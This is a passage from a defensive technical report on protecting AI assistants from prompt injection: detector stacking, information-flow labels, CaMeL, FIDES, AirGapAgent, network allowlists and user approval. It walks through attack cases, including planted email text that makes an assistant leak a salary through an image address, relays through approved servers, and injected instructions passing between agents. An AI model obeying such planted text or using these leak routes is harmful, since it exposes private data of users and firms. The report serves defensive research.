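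Combining detectors helps less than multiplying their miss rates would suggest, because an email that gets past one detector is more likely to get past another. In the later test, the classifier, the judge and two versions of TaskTracker together missed about 50 of the 25,323 emails, while the judge alone missed about 150. If the four detectors' mistakes had been independent, together they would have missed about two.

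Adding layers of defence can also make an assistant less useful. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of legitimate emails, the limit Abdelnabi and colleagues set for theirs, would hide those emails from the assistant. Guo and colleagues found that most extra safeguards helped the original GPT-5 Mini. After hierarchy training, however, the safeguards added little security and caused a larger loss of ability, and some made the model less secure. Their output monitor was still worth using against attackers who could revise their attempts.

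The number of attempts an attack needs matters most when each attempt takes the attacker time or risks discovery. Several hundred strange emails to one personnel office might alert the firm long before any of them worked. But an attacker with access to the same assistant can test the emails on a private account and send only the one that succeeds.

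## Defences that limit what untrusted text can reach

An attacker who can test many attempts may eventually find wording that gets past a model or a detector. Wording doesn't affect ordinary code that checks only where data came from and where it is about to go. A developer can therefore assume the model will follow instructions in a stranger's email, and use such code to limit what the model can do next.

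Microsoft (2025) calls such limits deterministic in an account of its own defences published the month after EchoLeak became public. A deterministic defence guarantees that a particular attack fails whatever the model does, while a probabilistic one, such as a classifier, makes an attack less likely to succeed. Microsoft prefers deterministic defences but can't use them everywhere. For example, nobody yet knows how to detect planted instructions deterministically.

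### Labels on the memo and the email

Information-flow control labels data by source and secrecy, and uses ordinary code to enforce where data with each label may go. The computer scientist Dorothy Denning published a mathematical model of it in 1976. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, Microsoft, 2025) applies it to AI agents.

Every item in the context gets a trust label and a secrecy label, which can be a list of the people allowed to read it. Anything made from two items is untrusted if either of them was, and its permitted readers are the people who could read both:

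readers(*x* and *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

A language model mixes everything in its context, so the code has to assume that each item may have influenced each word of the output. In the payroll example, the labels are:

| Item | Trust | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt and employee's question | Trusted | Anyone (the default in Costa and colleagues' design) |
| Payroll memo | Trusted | Payroll and personnel staff |
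| Outside email | Untrusted | The stranger and the employee |
| Anything the model writes after reading them all | Untrusted | The employee |

The last row follows from the others because the email makes the result untrusted, and only the employee may read both the email and the memo.

Suppose the model obeys the planted text and adds an image to its answer about leave pay, with the salary of 61,400 in the image's address. Before showing the answer's text, the code checks that everyone who will see it is a permitted reader. Only the employee will see it, and the employee is permitted, so the code shows the text. Loading the image would send the salary to an outside server whose owner is not a permitted reader, so the code blocks that request.

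The check uses the output's label and does not search for the number 61,400. If the model had written "about 5,117 a month", translated the figure or encoded it, the output would have had the same label and the code would have refused the same request.

Costa and colleagues give two rules for such checks. The first allows a tool call with real consequences only if nothing untrusted influenced it. The second allows data into a channel only if everyone who can read the channel may read the data. The image request breaks both rules. If the planted text made the assistant send the stranger the firm's public phone number, that would break only the first. The second rule alone limits what data an attacker can get, but it doesn't stop the attacker from steering the assistant.

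The same check would refuse the request even if the email were innocent. Suppose the stranger is an honest supplier who asked how leave pay works, and the employee wants to reply with the rule from the memo. The rule may be harmless, but it has the memo's label, and the supplier isn't on the list. Labels also build up during a conversation. After a few questions, the employee may be the only person allowed to read everything in the context, so the assistant can't send anything to anyone else without asking. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to keep restrictive labels out of the context.

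### CaMeL: planning without reading

A system can use one model to decide what to do and another to read the outside text. Willison proposed this division in 2023 as the dual LLM pattern, and Debenedetti and colleagues turned it into a working system, CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues describe how CaMeL works in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026).

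A planning model sees the user's request and a description of the available tools, and writes a short Python program. For the payroll question, the program might search the firm's documents and mail for leave pay, have a second model extract the rule from the results, and show that rule to the employee. The planning model never sees the search results. The second model reads them, including the stranger's email, but has no tools. Ordinary code runs the program, tracks which data each value depends on, and checks a security policy before each tool call.

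This gives CaMeL control-flow integrity, which means that untrusted text can affect which of the program's existing branches runs but can't add a step. Even if the stranger's email misleads the second model, it can't make the assistant search for more payroll files or send a message that the plan didn't include.

Control-flow integrity is not enough if the plan already contains the step the attacker needs. Suppose the employee asks the assistant to answer the outside email. The program will find the email, look up the leave rule, have the second model draft a reply and send it to the sender. If the planted text makes the second model put the salary in the draft, every step still runs as planned. The security policy has to stop this, for example by blocking emails that contain private data the recipient isn't allowed to read, so CaMeL needs labels too.

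Peters-Gill and colleagues report that CaMeL was much more secure than spotlighting and two other common defences on AgentDojo, the test of agents that use tools, with a comparatively modest drop in completed tasks. One of the researchers, Ilia Shumailov, also worked on CaMeL.

Their own study found that the protection can fail when several CaMeL agents work together. In their test, a user asked the agents to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. One agent read the applicant database, a second coordinated the work and a third sent messages. All three used CaMeL with GPT-5.2. The database contained a planted instruction to send the applicants' data to an outside address.

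The first two agents followed their plans. But the coordinating agent put the summary, including the planted text, into its instruction to the third agent. The third agent's planning model treated that instruction as a trusted user request and added an email to the outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to the next.

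Multi-CaMeL, the proposed remedy, sends instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2% rate suggests that the test's standard attacks rarely exploit the gap left by running CaMeL on each agent separately, but it does not show that the gap is safe to leave open. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks, though the loss was modest for the strongest of the five models tested.

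These experiments ran CaMeL without security policies, because the results would have depended on which policies the researchers chose. They measure how well CaMeL protects against added steps, but don't test whether it would keep a salary out of a reply the user had requested.

### FIDES: labels that follow the data

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built, lets its planning model see the results of one tool before choosing the next, rather than fixing the whole plan in advance. When a tool returns something with a more restrictive label than the conversation's, the code stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name, so the conversation keeps its old label.

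The version that Costa and colleagues tested hid only untrusted data. In the payroll example, it would show the planning model the memo but hide the body of the stranger's email. The model could then answer the leave question from the memo without reading the planted text. It could also pass the hidden email to a tool by name, and the code would fill in the contents.

If the task requires reading the email, the planning model can either ask a separate model without tools to summarise it or open the variable directly. The summary goes into another variable with the same label. Opening the original variable makes the whole conversation untrusted, and the code then blocks some later actions.

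The full design also allows a compromise, in which the separate model may answer only yes or no, or choose from a fixed list. A yes or no is too short to contain planted instructions. A developer could therefore let the agent check untrusted mail for a meeting request and then create a calendar entry.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on 97 user tasks and 36 attack tasks from AgentDojo, in a simulated office, travel agency, bank and Slack workspace. With no attack under way, GPT-4o completed these shares of the user tasks:

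| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The second row shows the damage labels can do as they spread. In the Slack tasks, an ordinary agent soon reads an untrusted message, and the checks then block most of what it tries. Travel tasks were hardly affected because their policy let many tools run in an untrusted context as long as no secret leaked.

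FIDES recovered part of the loss. With checks on, it averaged 50% across the four settings, compared with 42% for the ordinary agent. The unprotected agent averaged 84%, so protection lowered the average score on GPT-4o by about 34 percentage points. Costa and colleagues call the loss modest and emphasise a gap of only 6.3% with OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, but that comparison had the checks off on both sides. With the checks on, switching to o1 raised FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent from 8 points to 16, and its score on the travel tasks from 41% to 68%. Both models are old, and a current model would probably handle the variables better.

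A better model can't recover all the lost tasks, because some of them require the agent to choose its actions based on an outside document. In the banking tests, for example, the user may ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Costa and colleagues classed 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks as dependent on data in this way, but only 5% of the office tasks. When FIDES blocks a payment because the instruction came from an untrusted file, the task counts as failed even though the system worked as designed.

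Attacks succeeded 152 times against the unprotected agent, 21 times against FIDES without checks, and never against FIDES with checks. Two of the researchers' choices make that last result less impressive. They labelled as untrusted every field in which AgentDojo plants attacks, but a firm has no list of where attacks will appear. They also reviewed AgentDojo's scores by hand and stopped counting some cases as successes, including attacks that changed text without changing the agent's actions or revealing a secret.

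Zero successful attacks against a defence that labels data is stronger evidence of security than the same result for a model trained to resist attacks, because an attacker can't change an email's label by rewriting the email. Repeated attempts therefore don't help unless the labels or the rules contain a mistake.

### What the guarantee covers

Costa and colleagues prove that their label checks can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Let *d*₁ and *d*₂ be two versions of the firm's data that differ only in secrets, and let *g* be the combined effect on the data of the steps the agent took. Then

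if *d*₁ and *d*₂ look the same to an outsider, so do *g*(*d*₁) and *g*(*d*₂)

For example, the memo might give the salary as 61,400 in one version and 58,900 in the other. If the agent takes the same steps in both cases, the stranger sees the same thing.

But the secret can affect which steps the agent takes. If the assistant sends the stranger a polite acknowledgement only when the salary is above 60,000, the acknowledgement reveals something about the salary without containing any part of it. Explicit secrecy doesn't rule out these indirect flows, or clues such as the timing of a request. Noninterference, a stricter property defined by Goguen and Meseguer, would rule out the indirect flows, but Costa and colleagues rejected it because the agent could do almost nothing visible to outsiders after reading a secret.

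CaMeL has the same kind of gap. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby et al., 2026) describes a case where a program skips a branch that depends on a secret. CaMeL then never marks the value that the branch would have changed, even though its staying unchanged reveals something about the secret.

The exemption for short answers in FIDES can also leak data if an attacker uses it often enough. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, and 17 of them can identify any whole-number salary below 131,072. A developer who allows such answers therefore has to limit how many the agent can release. Garby and colleagues note that the FIDES evaluation didn't use this exemption, so the AgentDojo results don't show how safe it is.

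All of this depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues used an email's sender and recipients to infer who may read it, though someone may have forwarded it since. Trust is harder to infer. If a colleague pastes the stranger's email into an internal document, the code may label the document as trusted. The secrecy rule would still stop the salary from reaching the stranger, because the memo's label hasn't changed. But a policy that relaxed the secrecy rule whenever the context was trusted would allow the disclosure.

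### From research to products

In May 2026, Microsoft added FIDES as an experimental feature to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes that version and experimental support in GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal. Microsoft also worked with GitHub on the server that agents use to access code repositories. The server can now label content from public repositories as public and untrusted, and content from private ones as private and trusted.

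These labels address an attack that researchers had demonstrated on coding agents. Planted text in a public repository makes an agent copy data from a private repository into a public comment. The code blocks the comment once the agent has read both repositories. It does not interrupt an agent that works only in public repositories or only in private ones.

Microsoft also gives an office example with no attacker. Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered email. Priya has sent Alex an early look at the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't entitled to the figures, has sent a message that needs a reply. After the agent reads both emails, only Alex may see what it writes, because only he is allowed to see both: {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}. The agent therefore has to ask before replying to Marco. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the agent could send the reply without asking.

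Label checks of this kind prevent ordinary mistakes as well as attacks, which gives firms another reason to adopt them. But Copilot CLI still enforces policies for only some of the GitHub server's tools and doesn't support other servers. For a new server, a developer has to write a labelling function and a policy for each tool, or choose ready-made ones. Neither product is Microsoft 365 Copilot, which EchoLeak and ReLeak targeted.

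*The Claws in Plain Sight* by Dong and colleagues extends the approach with a monitor that checks the purpose of a tool call and the field containing the data, as well as the destination. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) applies information-flow control to privacy leaks from agents, and *Flowsh* (2026) applies it to the command shell through which an agent runs programs.

### Simpler limits

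A firm can also limit an assistant without tracking labels through everything it does. Each measure below stops the payroll attack at a different step:

| Limit | What it stops | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Keep outside mail out of the search | The planted text never enters the context | Answers that depend on outside mail |
| Give the model only the data the task needs | The salary is not there to disclose | Some tasks that turn out to need more data |
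| Stop answers from loading outside content | The image request | Outside pictures and previews |
| Restrict which servers the assistant can contact | Requests by tools and programs to the stranger's server | Research on the open web |
| Ask the user before sending anything | The transfer, if the user notices the salary | Time and attention |

Reddy and Gujral argue that Copilot should never have put outside email in the same context as internal documents, and that strict separation could have blocked EchoLeak. They report that Microsoft's patches apparently added options to stop Copilot from using outside communications in some contexts. Excluding all outside email would protect the personnel office completely against the stranger's email, but the assistant could no longer retrieve messages from job applicants or pension providers.

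A firm can instead keep protected data out of the model's context window. Microsoft lets customers put sensitivity labels on files and stop Copilot from summarising them. This works for files that few people ask about, such as merger plans, but is impractical for files that staff need Copilot to work with, such as payroll files in a payroll office.

**Giving the model less data.** Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *AirGapAgent*, automated the choice of what to withhold. Their agent deals with outsiders on a user's behalf, for example to book a restaurant table. Before any contact, a first model receives the task and the user's data, and selects the items that the task requires. A second model talks to the outsider and sees only that selection:

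selected data = *M*(task, all data)

answer = *A*(outsider's question, task, selected data)

The outsider's question doesn't appear in the first line, so it can't influence the selection. If the outsider asks for something the selection left out, the agent can refer the request to the user.

The researchers tested AirGapAgent on eight kinds of task, using 20 fictional people with 26 facts each. The simulated attacker asked for a fact irrelevant to the task and invented a reason to share it, such as an alien invasion. An ordinary agent running on Google's Gemini Ultra protected 94% of the private data when the attacker asked without a pretext, but only 45% under this attack. AirGapAgent protected 97% under the same attack, but was slightly worse at providing the facts a task required.

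The payroll case is harder because the memo has the leave rule and the salary in the same passage, whereas the facts in the experiment were separate entries such as age and diet. The design also assumes that an attacker has written none of the user's data, but a personnel employee's mailbox contains text from strangers. A first model that read the mailbox to make its selection would read the planted text too. Selecting from the memo alone would be safer.

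An interface that never loads outside images closes the route that EchoLeak used. Microsoft says it blocked this route deterministically after the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a case, then looked for variants and also blocked certain untrusted links.

A list of approved servers is safe only if none of them forwards requests to other servers. In EchoLeak, the browser policy allowed images from a Microsoft service that would fetch outside addresses, and this service relayed the data. ReLeak's image route also went through a Microsoft server. Microsoft's later work on labels treats a link to any server not explicitly approved as a public channel, but an approved server that forwards requests would defeat that rule too.

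**Restricting the network.** *Silent Egress* by Lan and colleagues compared network limits with instructions to the model, using the small Qwen model that had nearly always sent out the secret key. It tested each defence in 30 runs with the same planted text.

| Defence | Runs in which the agent tried to contact the attacker | Runs in which it succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Warning in the system prompt | 67% | 67% |
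| Markers around outside text | 100% | 100% |
| Both of these | 57% | 57% |
| List of approved servers | 100% | 0% |

The list of approved servers didn't reduce how often the model tried to send the key, but every request failed because the attacker's server was not on the list. The result of zero leaks therefore follows from the design and doesn't depend on the thirty runs, which would normally be weak evidence on their own.

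A real attacker would look for a server that the defence allows. Lan and colleagues mention legitimate sites that the attacker has taken over, and trusted sites that forward visitors to any address. They also tested a filter that blocked requests containing words such as "password" or "secret". The filter triggered in only 23% of runs, and it blocked the request each time. They suggest that the model sometimes reworded the key, but that doesn't explain why no reworded key reached the attacker.

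### Choosing two out of three

An assistant needs some contact with the outside world to be useful, so developers have to decide which limits to combine. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which builds on Willison's lethal trifecta, suggests as a rule of thumb that an agent working without supervision should have at most two of three properties in one session: it processes untrustworthy input, has access to private data or sensitive systems, and can change things or communicate with the outside.

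For the payroll assistant, this leaves three designs. It can read only mail from trusted senders, so the planted text never enters. It can read any mail but no payroll files, so it has no salary data to disclose. Or it can read both but send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. Meta also allows an agent to switch designs partway through a session. For example, it can research a question on the web, then permanently give up outside communication before it opens internal files.

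The rule is easy to apply to a diagram, but the diagram has to be complete. A developer who looked only at Copilot's tools, for example, would have missed the route that EchoLeak used. Developers also need to check what carries over between sessions. Meta defines a new session as one with a fresh context window, but planted text can remain in an agent's persistent memory, as in Leong's experiments.

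Many of the most useful office tasks need all three properties. For example, an agent that answers a supplier's question from internal records must read outside text, use private data and send a reply. In such cases, Meta advises having a person approve the action or finding another reliable check. Meta admits that approval is disruptive or ineffective for agents that work in the background.

### Asking the user

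Some products already require user approval. Microsoft gives the example of Copilot in Outlook, which can draft an email but leaves the user to approve and send it. This stops the attack if the employee reads the draft and notices a colleague's salary in it.

When attacks are rare, people can become careless about approving requests. Suppose an assistant asks for approval 50 times a day over 250 working days, and one of those 12,500 requests comes from an attack. An employee who approves them all unread will be right 99.99% of the time, and will learn from experience that the requests are safe. Costa and colleagues call this confirmation fatigue, and Microsoft writes that constant approvals make people less vigilant.

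Even an attentive user may not have enough information to judge a request. Lan and colleagues point out that planted text can present the request as a routine connection check, so the employee sees a question about connectivity that doesn't mention a salary.

Labels can reduce the number of these questions and make the rest easier to answer. If the labels show that every recipient may read a message, the code can skip the question about secrecy. The remaining questions can name the people who would gain access and show which outside text influenced the action. "This will send information from the payroll memo to someone outside the firm" is easier to judge than "Load image?" If labels removed 49 of every 50 questions, the employee would face one a day. Microsoft gives no measurements of how many questions its version removes or how well people answer the rest.

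### False answers

These checks don't ensure that an answer is true. Suppose the stranger's email falsely claims that staff on leave lose their pay after two weeks, and the assistant repeats this to the employee. The employee is allowed to read both the email and the answer, so no data has leaked. If the employee then stops a colleague's pay, the assistant's code can't block that harmful action because a person carried it out.

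Costa and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with summaries. Instructions in an email can make the separate model return an empty summary, and FIDES will deliver it. A stricter policy could require that every word of a message come from trusted data, but then the assistant could never forward a summary of outside mail. Meta also lists misinformation in an agent's response among the outcomes its rule doesn't prevent. Keeping outside mail out of the search would prevent this false answer, but it would also exclude legitimate information in other outside emails.

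Flow control can also miss a scope violation in which the planted text makes the assistant include the colleague's salary only in its answer to the employee. An assistant that checks only outward flows will display the salary, because the employee has permission to read it.
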